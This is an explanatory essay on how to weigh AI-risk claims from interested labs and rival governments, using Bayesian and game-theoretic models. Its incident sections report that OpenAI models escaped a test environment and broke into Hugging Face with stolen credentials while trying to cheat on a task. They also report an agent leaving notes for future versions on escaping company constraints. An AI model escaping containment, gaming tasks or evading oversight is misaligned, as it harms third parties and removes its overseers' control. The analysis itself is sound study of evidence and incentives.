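# Discounting AI risk evidence produced by interested labs and rival states

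## What is source discounting, and who stands to gain from claims about AI risk?

Source discounting means giving evidence less weight because of doubts about who produced it. People discount advertisements and the testimony of witnesses related to the accused. The practice has become a central difficulty in the debate over catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause mass deaths, cripple infrastructure or slip out of human control. The difficulty arises because so much of the evidence comes from interested sources, which gain or lose depending on what others conclude from it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run most of the tests and keep most of the records. Governments, also interested sources, add their own findings, and the United States and China are competing over the technology.

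### One incident and its readers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) sets out OpenAI's account, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of an internal testing environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and used stolen credentials. OpenAI said they were trying to cheat on the task it had set them, and acknowledged that it had lowered their guardrails for the test.

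*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the rival company Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript and wondered whether the top-level agent had known what its subagents were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted thirteen points for OpenAI to explain, including whether the two models had colluded. The security specialist Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off."

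The White House said it was monitoring the matter, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). In January, David Sacks, its leading technology adviser and a longtime technology investor, had already called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States (Fortune, 2026).

China's foreign ministry offered no interpretation of the incident. The transcript it published the day after OpenAI's announcement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026*, does not mention it. AI came up in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026*, but only because a reporter asked about an American accusation that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had copied a US model. The state-run Global Times' *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* (2026), whose title means roughly "Unprecedented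 AI loss-of-control accident! China to the rescue", accepted that OpenAI had lost control of its models. It emphasized that American closed models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. It also accused OpenAI of using the announcement to sell its products.

### Marking down and throwing out

The source discount is the reduction in weight that a reader gives a piece of evidence because of doubts about who produced it. Suppose a reader would become much more worried on hearing of the break-in from a disinterested laboratory, and only somewhat more worried on hearing the same from OpenAI. The difference is the discount. At its largest it cancels the report, and the reader goes on believing whatever he or she believed before. It does not push belief below that point. Anyone who treats a developer's warning as evidence that there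 is no danger needs a further argument, namely that the developer would be likelier to issue the warning if the danger were absent. (The arithmetic comes in the next section.)

Source discounting differs from rejecting a claim outright because of where it came from, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If someone profits when others believe a statement, that is a reason to rely less on that person's word. The statement may still be true, and the profit motive does not weaken support for it from other sources.

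In one example of source discounting, after the July incident, a Bluesky user told the columnist in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models." The columnist replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had attacked a partner and that law enforcement had become involved, and compared the objection to the old claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A consistent sceptic should give the column less weight for that reason, but most of the reply still holds, since Hugging Face had called in law enforcement before OpenAI said anything in public.

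Officials also dismiss claims because of where they come from. Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reports that Sacks attributed public hostility to AI to a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", a theory about the opinion's origin that doesn't address its merits. In September 2026, US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had systematically mined American models. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, then credited China's progress to self-reliance. Although that dispute was about copying rather than danger, someone who responds to a finding without reading it is responding to whoever made it.

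Klonick's criticism of OpenAI is more careful, and it shows how a reader can discount a source claim by claim. Klonick, a law professor, objects that OpenAI described its own control failure "in the register of awe" shortly before an expected stock market listing, but does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims without question and so advertises them.

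OpenAI's announcement combined claims that deserve different treatment. The claim that a break-in happened hardly depends on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face described it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The claim that OpenAI's models did it is a report against interest, because it hurts the company. A panellist in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* said that "no lab would want this incident." The discount should fall mostly on the suggestion that the models escaped through sheer ability, and not because somebody had built the enclosure badly. That suggestion makes OpenAI look good, and in July it rested almost wholly on evidence that OpenAI held. Hugging Face is not a disinterested witness either. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called the autonomy of the attack "quite mind-blowing", and the company later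 joined OpenAI's trusted access programme.

### What a stranger can check

The less a reader must take on trust, the less the producer's motives matter. Evidence about AI risk varies enormously in this respect.

Opinions and probability estimates are the hardest claims to check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, puts the odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade above 10%. An outsider can examine the reasoning behind such an estimate and the forecaster's record, but can't measure the probability itself. Dated predictions are slightly easier to check. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents acting in a swarm could seize control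 of the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Anyone can check after a year whether this has happened, but because he said "could" and "unless", he would not necessarily be wrong if it hasn't.

An incident report describes a single event that nobody can rerun, so checking it depends on the logs. When the harm reaches a third party, the victim has logs too. Hugging Face, for instance, had more than 17,000 entries from the July attack. When the harm stays inside the lab, outsiders have no second set of records to compare. For example, Platformer quotes a Reuters report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints.

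Anyone to whom the developer gives access can in principle reproduce test results on a closed model, which runs only on the company's own servers. Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" in widely used software. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* pointed out that outsiders had no independent way to verify this while only a small group of corporate customers had access. A program's maintainer can confirm a single flaw once someone reports it, but checking the broader claim about what the model can do, and how reliably, requires access to the model.

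Researchers don't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines during the attack, and a sceptic with enough hardware could repeat a safety test on it in the same way. The result would apply to that model but would provide little direct evidence about a stronger model whose weights aren't public.

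Claims backed by published code and data are the easiest to check, because any competent person can rerun the analysis and look for mistakes. It hardly matters who wrote the analysis, but selection is still a concern, since a company may publish the studies that suit it and withhold the others.

Even when two laboratories run the same test and agree on the score, they can still disagree about whether it indicates danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

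### Why developers hold the evidence

The most worrying claims tend to concern the newest models, for which the evidence is harder to check, partly because the laboratories see it first. Axios notes that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they often warn about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe.

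The records are internal as well. Guancha's *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives a chronology of the July incident. OpenAI's agent began trying to leave its test environment around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI staff did not find the trail in their own logs until 18 or 19 July. People familiar with OpenAI's training process said that the company runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. (OpenAI said the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them when asked.) The decisive evidence therefore sat unread for more than a week in logs that nobody outside OpenAI could have checked.

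The law did little to force the release of such records. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed AI regulation does not cover models used only inside a company, where this breach began. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas, with gaps that included safety practices and pre-deployment testing. Their "trust but verify" remedy includes protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. A company that believes its model could serve as a weapon also has a legitimate reason to withhold it from outsiders, but doing so prevents them from checking whether the company is right.

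Ignoring interested sources altogether would discard nearly everything anyone knows about the most capable systems. A year without publicly reported incidents is not reassuring either. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests, based on how long OpenAI took to respond, that other serious autonomous incidents may have occurred without becoming public.

### Which way the interest points

To discount a claim about AI risk, a reader has to know which way its producer is likely to lean, and that depends on the audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos and compared it to a firm that builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. Klonick later made a similar complaint about OpenAI. But a dangerous product can also drive customers away. Jake Williams of IANS Research asked why any enterprise would trust OpenAI with sensitive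 data again if the July breach was a control failure.

Governments, too, can have reasons both to play down AI risk and to play it up. Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that critics blamed the administration's closeness to the industry for its limited response to the summer's incidents. But Klonick also describes the administration using export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, and a government that wants such powers can use alarming evidence to justify them.

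The table lists gains that are open to each party. It does not show that anyone has acted on them.

| Party | Possible gain from overstating risk | Possible gain from understating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Investors and customers impressed by the models' power; rules that smaller firms cannot afford (the regulatory capture charge) | Fewer legal duties, less liability, customers who stay |
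| Their competitors | Restrictions on a rival's models | A rival's breakthrough looks like hype; fewer limits on their own releases |
| Investors | Higher valuations for firms that seem formidable | No shutdowns or delays that cut returns |
| Critics of the industry | Attention, and support for the laws they want | Support for the view that AI is oversold; more attention for harms such as lost jobs |
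| Safety organisations | Donations and political influence | Good relations with the developers whose models they study |
| US government | A case for chip controls on China and for powers over domestic firms | Faster development in the race with China; industry support |
| Chinese government | A case against American firms and for its own governance proposals | Room for Chinese developers; a weaker case for foreign controls |

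Every cell in the table is filled, so "follow the money" settles little here. Some parties support opposing positions within a few weeks. Platformer notes that OpenAI has reportedly lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models and also signed a letter defending open models, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. The columnist considers Nvidia's accompanying security alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations mostly a lobbying effort that presents open models as safety tools while regulators consider limits on them.

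### Same report, different beliefs

Two governments can reason competently about the same report and still reach different conclusions because they trust its producer to different degrees. This is a serious problem for cooperation, because an agreement to slow down or restrict some kind of AI requires each side to give something up, and each must think the danger justifies the sacrifice. If Washington takes an American company's warning almost at face value while Beijing discounts it heavily, Washington will see Beijing's refusal to agree as reckless, and Beijing will see the proposal as a pretext.

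Chinese officials had particular difficulty judging claims about Mythos because they could not examine the model themselves. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and the company refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, which cites The New York Times. One Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* said "nobody knows yet" whether Anthropic had judged the danger correctly.

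Even so, Beijing does not seem to have dismissed the claims. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. The distrust was directed at what Americans wanted to do about such risks. Li (2026), writing from a Chinese institute of international relations in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, saw power concentrating in a few technology giants and a sharper geopolitical contest. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a post by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuantantian, which described American proposals for "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. A state may therefore believe a finding about AI risk but discount the proposed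 remedy, and the suspicion between the two countries gives it reasons to do so.

A warning that comes with a request invites source discounting. Amodei's September essay argued both for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as Castillo and Chan report. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded by complaining of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", in the wording of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Neither reply addressed whether Amodei's prediction was sound. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) had made a similar point in July, that Washington and Beijing spent the week arguing over whose models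 other countries should use when the important news was what a model had done.

Public statements also make it hard for each side to tell what the other believes. In July President Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai of the risk of losing control of AI, the first time he is known to have done so. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that the speech does not make clear whether China's leaders use the phrase as safety researchers do, to include systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. An American negotiator has to guess which meaning is intended. Neither government is likely to accept burdensome limits on its own developers while it suspects that the other is only pretending to be worried.

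## How much weight should evidence lose when its source may be biased?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the source discount. It is simplest in odds. A 10% probability of danger is odds of 1 to 9, and someone who hears a report multiplies those odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

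The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the report if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if there is no danger.

A reader might initially see a 10% chance that a new AI model can break out of its test environment, which is odds of 1:9. An honest tester reports danger with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, so a report of danger has a likelihood ratio of 9. That report raises the reader's odds to 9:9, a probability of 50%.

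Readers who doubt the tester don't need a separate rule for discounting the evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio, which readers can use to update their beliefs as they would with any other evidence.

### What a little suspicion costs

Now let the reader suspect that the tester gains from alarm. With probability r the tester is honest and behaves as before. Otherwise the tester cries danger whatever the test showed. The likelihood ratio of an alarm becomes

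(0.9r + 1 − r) / (0.1r + 1 − r)

| Chance that the tester is honest (r) | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of danger after the alarm | Chance that the tester is honest after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 35% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 27% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16% | 15% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0% |

The first doubts about a tester's honesty weaken its evidence the most. A reader who is 90% sure that the tester is honest (r = 0.9) still loses almost half of the likelihood ratio, because honest testers rarely give false alarms and dishonest ones always do. At that level of trust, dishonest testers account for more than half of the probability of a false alarm.

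For a reader who initially trusts the tester at 80%, the right answer after the alarm is 27%. The alarm is also evidence about the tester, because an honest tester would have raised it only 18% of the time (a tenth of 0.9 plus nine tenths of 0.1), while a dishonest one was certain to. Hearing it therefore cuts the chance that the tester is honest from 80% to 42%. The answer is 50% if the tester is honest and 10% if not, and averaging these using the updated chance of honesty gives 27%. Using the original 80% would give 42%, which is too high. Noor and Yang (2026) analyse this kind of reader in general in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They show that someone who seems to underreact to information may be following Bayes' rule while allowing for the chance that the information is not what its provider says it is.

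The alarm is pure noise only at r = 0, and even then the reader stays at 10%. No value of r takes the ratio below 1. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the source were more likely to give it when there was no danger, as with a company that hid real dangers and advertised imaginary ones. If such a company raised the alarm 30% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the ratio would be one half, and the alarm would lower the reader's estimate from 10% to about 5%. Modellers disagree about whether to allow for this. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes an alternative, "no anti-updating", in which people ignore evidence once they trust it too little.

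A better test adds little when people doubt the source. If the honest tester had a perfect test, the ratio would be 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5, and the reader would end at 18% instead of 16%. Keeping the old test and raising r to 0.8 would bring the reader to 27%. Hahn and colleagues plot the same levelling out for a source with a 60% chance of being reliable. Past a certain point, even extremely strong evidence from that source hardly changes belief.

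Medical researchers have argued over whether this ceiling is real. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, held that a finding is less likely to be true when financial interests are greater and researchers have more freedom in how they analyse their data. His model includes a bias term that plays the same role as 1 − r does here. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that the model "severely diminishes the evidential value of studies", even of analyses that pool many trials. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, denied having claimed that no study could be convincing, and presented the ceiling as a useful feature of the model. The objection is sound against anyone who uses a single r for a whole company. A large test with published data is harder to fake than a remark in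 an interview, so r should be higher for the test. Once the reader has chosen r for a particular report, the ceiling still applies to that report.

Surprising reports lose the most weight when their source may be biased. Suppose the honest tester switches to a stricter test that raises an alarm with probability 0.09 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio is still 9, and a fully trusting reader still ends at 50%. But at r = 0.5 the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the reader hardly moves from 10%, because honest alarms are now so rare that an alarm mostly suggests a dishonest tester. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which people suspect is a scam because the request is odd. Similarly, evidence that outsiders can check matters more when a frontier developer reports something unprecedented than when it reports something ordinary.

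### Reports against interest

When the same alarm-prone tester reports that the model is safe, the reader should not discount the report. A dishonest tester in this example never reports safety, so the report must come from an honest one. The probability of a safe report is 0.1r if the danger is real and 0.9r if it is not. The r cancels, leaving a ratio of 1 to 9, so the report counts against the danger by the full factor of 9. The reader's estimate of the danger falls from 10% to about 1%, whether r is 0.8 or 0.05.

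A report that goes against its source's interest deserves more belief than the source's other statements. For example, if a developer is suspected of playing down danger, its warnings keep their full weight, while its reassurances lose most of theirs.

How much to discount evidence depends heavily on the direction of its source's bias. In July, OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. A reader who thinks OpenAI mainly wants to reassure customers and regulators should give the admission nearly full weight. A reader who thinks OpenAI benefits when its models seem powerful should treat it like the alarm in the table, even if both readers consider the company equally honest.

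The full weight of 9 also depends on the strong assumption that a dishonest source never speaks against its interest. If the dishonest tester instead reports safety one time in ten, at random, perhaps to appear balanced, the weight of a safety report at r = 0.5 drops from 9 to 5. Strategic senders have good reason to do this, and the next section covers them.

Distrusting an honest tester also leads to error. Suppose the tester is honest but the reader sets r at 0.5. The reader then discounts the tester's alarms but fully accepts its reassurances. Averaged over the reports an honest tester would give, the reader's belief in danger drops from 10% to about 4%. With correct trust, it would average exactly 10%. Noor and Yang classify this steady drift towards one conclusion as a form of biased updating. A reader who wrongly suspects every warning of being marketing will end up too calm, even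 if they follow the rules for updating on each report.

### Sources that share a motive

Readers who doubt one source tend to look for a second, but the second adds less if the same motive could have biased both.

Suppose two testers, each with r = 0.5, both report danger. If their motives are independent, the reader multiplies their ratios to get about 3, which gives a 25% probability of danger. If they share one motive, either both are honest or both report danger regardless of what they find. The joint ratio is then (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5), or about 1.8, which gives a probability of 17%, compared with 16% after one tester's report alone.

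| Testers who all report danger (r = 0.5) | Probability of danger, independent motives | Probability of danger, one shared motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 15% |

In the shared column, the probability falls after the second tester because perfect agreement starts to suggest the motive. Honest testers miss a real danger one time in ten, so if the danger is real, five of them would all raise the alarm only 59% of the time, while five corrupted testers would do so every time.

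Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found this effect in a more general model. Their instrument is either fully reliable or a "randomizer" that gives a positive result with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts. (The tester who always reports danger is the case where a = 1.) They prove that a second positive result from the same instrument, on a different test of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in that hypothesis. This happens most readily when the instrument was doubtful to begin with, a is high, and the tests are weak.

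They also found that independent sources are not always better. If an unreliable instrument would seldom give a positive result by chance, two positive results from it are a good sign that it works. In one of their examples, where the chance of such a result (a) is 0.2, two positive results from a single instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, and two from separate instruments raise it to 77%. This exception does not extend to interested sources that would report a positive result regardless of the truth (a = 1). In that case, when both reports concern the same test result, separate sources always give stronger support.

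For AI risk, the practical question is which sources share a motive. Two developers who compete for customers may both want investors to believe the technology is powerful. Their agreement that it is powerful is then worth little more than one statement, even if they dislike each other. Confirmation from someone with the opposite interest would help far more. Suppose a tester suspected of exaggerating reports danger, and so does a tester suspected of playing it down, each with r = 0.5. The second report runs against its source's interest, so it carries the full ratio of 9. The joint ratio is about 15.5, and the probability of danger rises to 63%, as high as five alarm-prone testers with independent motives could raise it. Two suspect parties can therefore produce persuasive evidence together, provided their motives are opposed on the point at issue.

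### When the direction of the bias is unknown

A frontier developer can gain by overstating or understating danger, as the previous section showed, so a reader may suspect bias without knowing its direction. Suppose a dishonest tester is equally likely to be one who always reports danger or one who always reassures. At r = 0.5, the likelihood ratio for an alarm is (0.45 + 0.25) / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 2.3. A reassurance is equally strong evidence in the other direction. The reader's initial 10% estimate rises to 21% after an alarm and falls to about 5% after a reassurance.

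The tester known to be alarm-prone had a ratio of 1.7 for alarms and the full 9 for reassurances. If the direction of the bias is unknown, alarms are slightly more credible than that and reassurances much less. A common inconsistency is to dismiss a company's warnings as hype and its safety claims as a cover-up, discounting each as if the company could only be dishonest in that direction. A 50% chance of dishonesty has to cover both possibilities. If the reader splits it evenly, both kinds of report lose much of their weight, but neither loses as much as it would if the source were known to be biased toward making that kind of report.

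### True results from an untrue sample

The dishonest tester discussed so far misreports its results. A laboratory can also mislead through selective publication, without making any false statements. It can run several tests, describe every published result accurately and withhold the rest.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests of the kind an honest tester uses, and publishes only those that show danger. If the model is safe, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the model is dangerous, at least one alarm is practically certain. A report that the laboratory has a test showing danger therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, instead of the 9 it would have if the laboratory had run only one test. The ratio is 5.2 with two tests and 2.4 with five. If the laboratory had published all ten results, with one alarm and nine reassurances, the reader would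 have had overwhelming evidence of safety. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory that publishes only its reassuring results.

To detect selective publication, readers need to know how many tests the laboratory ran and how it chose which to release. Checking the published test for mistakes will not reveal the selection, because the test may have none. The laboratory could provide the missing information by promising in advance to publish every result, if outsiders could verify that it kept the promise.

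A field can select results in this way even if no laboratory hides anything. If ten groups each run one test and only the group with a striking result writes it up, the same figure of 1.5 applies. This helps explain why Ioannidis listed a large number of teams pursuing the same result as a reason to doubt it.

The usual way to check a finding that may be biased is to repeat the study. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently. The paper lists publication bias among the causes, along with chance errors and small samples, and shows that findings that replicate are much more likely to be true. A developer's alarming result would likewise become more credible if it were replicated on the same model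 by someone who would have published either outcome. A replication by a second laboratory that published only alarming results would add much less.

### How an implausible report lowers trust in its source

The last column of the first table shows how the reader's trust in the tester changes with the message. After one alarm, the probability that the tester is honest falls from 50% to 15%. The size of the drop depends on what the reader already believed about the danger. A reader who began 90% sure of danger would have lowered the tester's probability of honesty only to 45%, because they expected an honest tester to raise an alarm.

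When a source's bias could point either way, the same report can raise one reader's trust in the source and lower another's. If both start with 50% trust, an alarm lowers trust to 26% for a reader who thought danger 10% likely and raises it to 62% for one who thought it 90% likely. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter derive the general rule for Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser, in the simplest case where a reliable source is always right. A positive report lowers trust whenever the reader's prior probability for the claim is below *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would give a positive report whether or not the claim is true.

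Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, use the example of Anna, who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. She reasonably trusts the acquaintance less afterwards and perhaps believes the claim very slightly more. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people asked to judge such cases do something similar.

The objection is that this method can entrench error, because it compares sources with the reader's opinion, which is itself in doubt, rather than with the facts. A reader who wrongly thinks a danger unlikely will trust each source that reports it less, give that source's next report less weight, and put more trust in sources that confirm what they already believed.

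Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how serious this is. Each simulated agent received ten reports about a claim from one source, whose accuracy ranged from always wrong to always right. Some agents followed Bovens and Hartmann's model. Others followed a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for a source that systematically says the opposite of the truth. A third group never adjusted their trust. When agents started with moderate trust in the source and gave the claim an even chance of being true, the three groups were about equally accurate. None could recognise a consistent liar, because an agent that starts out trusting can't tell one from a consistent truth-teller. Agents who knew in advance how often such claims were true judged their sources better, but their beliefs about the claim improved only a little.

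Part of the trouble comes from updating belief and trust separately after every report. If the earlier alarm-prone tester, with r = 0.5, gives one alarm and one reassurance based on separate tests, the reassurance proves the tester honest and restores the alarm to its full weight. The two then cancel, and the reader should be back at 10%. A reader who hears the reassurance first gets this right, but one who hears the alarm first discounts it, then takes the reassurance at full strength and ends at 2%. To avoid this mistake, the reader must reweigh the old alarm, which few people would think to do with a report they dismissed months ago.

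Reweighing everything together removes the effect of order, but Merdes and colleagues point out that the reader's starting trust then determines the weight of every report, and its influence never fades. After two alarms from one tester, a reader who began with r = 0.9 is at 46% and a reader who began with r = 0.5 is at 17%. Further alarms from that tester will not raise the second reader's figure.

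Henderson and Gebharter also prove that the same evidence can drive two careful readers apart just because they initially trust its sources differently, even if they agreed about the danger beforehand. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both start with a 10% probability of danger. An American laboratory then reports danger and a Chinese one reports safety, and neither government knows which way a dishonest laboratory would lean. If each government gives its own country's laboratory an 80% chance of being honest and the other's 20%, the American government ends at 27% and the Chinese government at 3%. With only one report, both estimates would have moved in the same direction, though by different amounts.

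The models lack an outside standard for reliability. Merdes and colleagues contrast them with judging a source by its record, which is possible with a pregnancy test because everyone eventually learns whether the result was right. Some claims about AI can be checked this way, such as reports of software flaws and dated forecasts, and a developer's record on them gives a reader some basis for choosing r. That record is a weaker guide to the developer's warnings of catastrophe, because nobody has been able to score those warnings and the motives behind them may differ.

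## What can be learned from a source that is trying to persuade?

The dishonest tester in the last section raised the alarm mechanically. Real companies and ministries choose their words based on how they expect readers to interpret them, and readers allow for that. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, which is a strategy for reporting and a strategy for reading reports where neither the sender nor the receiver could do better by changing only their own. What the receiver learns depends above all on whether the message can be checked.

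### Messages nobody can check

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such a message can carry. In the simplest case of its model, a danger has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer knows the severity, and a regulator who doesn't know it must choose a level of strictness on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal severity, while the developer wants it higher by a fixed amount b, perhaps because strict rules would keep out smaller rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's choice and that side's ideal.

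The developer cannot credibly report an exact severity here. Suppose b is 0.1 and the severity is 0.5. If the regulator took reports at face value, the developer would report 0.6. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on.

A developer can still be credible if its reports are vague. With b at 0.1, it can say "low", meaning danger below 0.3, or "high", meaning anything above. The regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, setting strictness at 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose danger is exactly 0.3 would like strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. A developer with milder danger does better by saying "low" and one with worse danger by saying "high", so both tell the truth.

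In general, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width w, N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Developer's bias (b) | Messages that survive | Boundaries between them | Reduction in the regulator's average squared error |
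|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The ranges widen towards the top, so a source with a reason to exaggerate is vaguest about the worst cases. At b = 0.1, a developer facing a danger of 0.35 and one facing 0.95 use the same word, and the second cannot credibly report that its danger is greater. Averaged over all severities, the regulator's strictness is 0.5, the same as with honest reports, and the regulator's mistakes harm the developer too. The developer would therefore be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

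Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Someone who dismisses everything a laboratory says about extinction is being consistent, but when b (the gap between their interests and the laboratory's) is small, they miss information that both sides would gain from sharing.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are close to pure cheap talk. Under the model, the figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science, above 10% within a decade, conveys little more than "high". But some of the model's assumptions fail here. The regulator in the model knows b, whereas Anthropic's readers disagree even about whether it is positive or negative. The model also assumes that the developer speaks only once, so it leaves out a real developer's need to protect its reputation.

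The model also reduces danger to a single number. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) consider experts who report on several things. An expert who wants every danger to look large cannot credibly call any one of them large, but may be able to rank them credibly. If a developer says that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology, readers raise one estimate and lower the other, so a developer that gains equally from both fears has no reason to reverse the order. This no longer holds if the developer has a special reason to stress one danger, such as a security product to sell.

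### Evidence the sender can hide but not fake

Verifiable disclosure is the sharing of evidence that the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Milgrom (1981) modelled it as a sales encounter in *Good News and Bad News*. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything.

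Suppose a developer wants customers to think its model is safe. Everyone knows it has run a safety test on which scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and it can publish its score or keep quiet. If customers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer scoring above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, and customers would learn to assume that score instead. Developers scoring between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and the average among the silent ones would fall to 12.5. This continues until customers take silence to mean zero, and even a developer that scored 5 is better off publishing.

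Milgrom, who credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, proves in one step that nothing relevant stays hidden from buyers in equilibrium. The salesman can always disclose everything, so his equilibrium report never leaves him worse off than full disclosure would. Buyers must therefore think at least as well of the product as the data warrant. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they could be too generous in some cases only if they were too harsh in others. Since they are never too harsh, they are never too generous either.

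Blanket dismissal is harder to defend when a source's reports can be checked than when they are cheap talk. Milgrom identified an equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman says nothing useful, but he rejected it as unreasonable because a buyer who received a precise, relevant and checkable report would not actually ignore it. Refusing on principle to read a laboratory's published code and data is unreasonable in the same way.

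Buyers with limited attention learn less. If they can take in only k results, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst of those. Readers of a launch announcement that shows six safety charts from sixty tests can likewise assume the other fifty-four results were no better than the worst of the six.

In AI, the evidence closest to being verifiable concerns models with downloadable weights, which outsiders can test for themselves. If every rival publishes its result on a standard safety test and one developer leaves it out, readers can infer that the score was poor. A published score for a closed model may be little more informative than a claim outsiders can't check.

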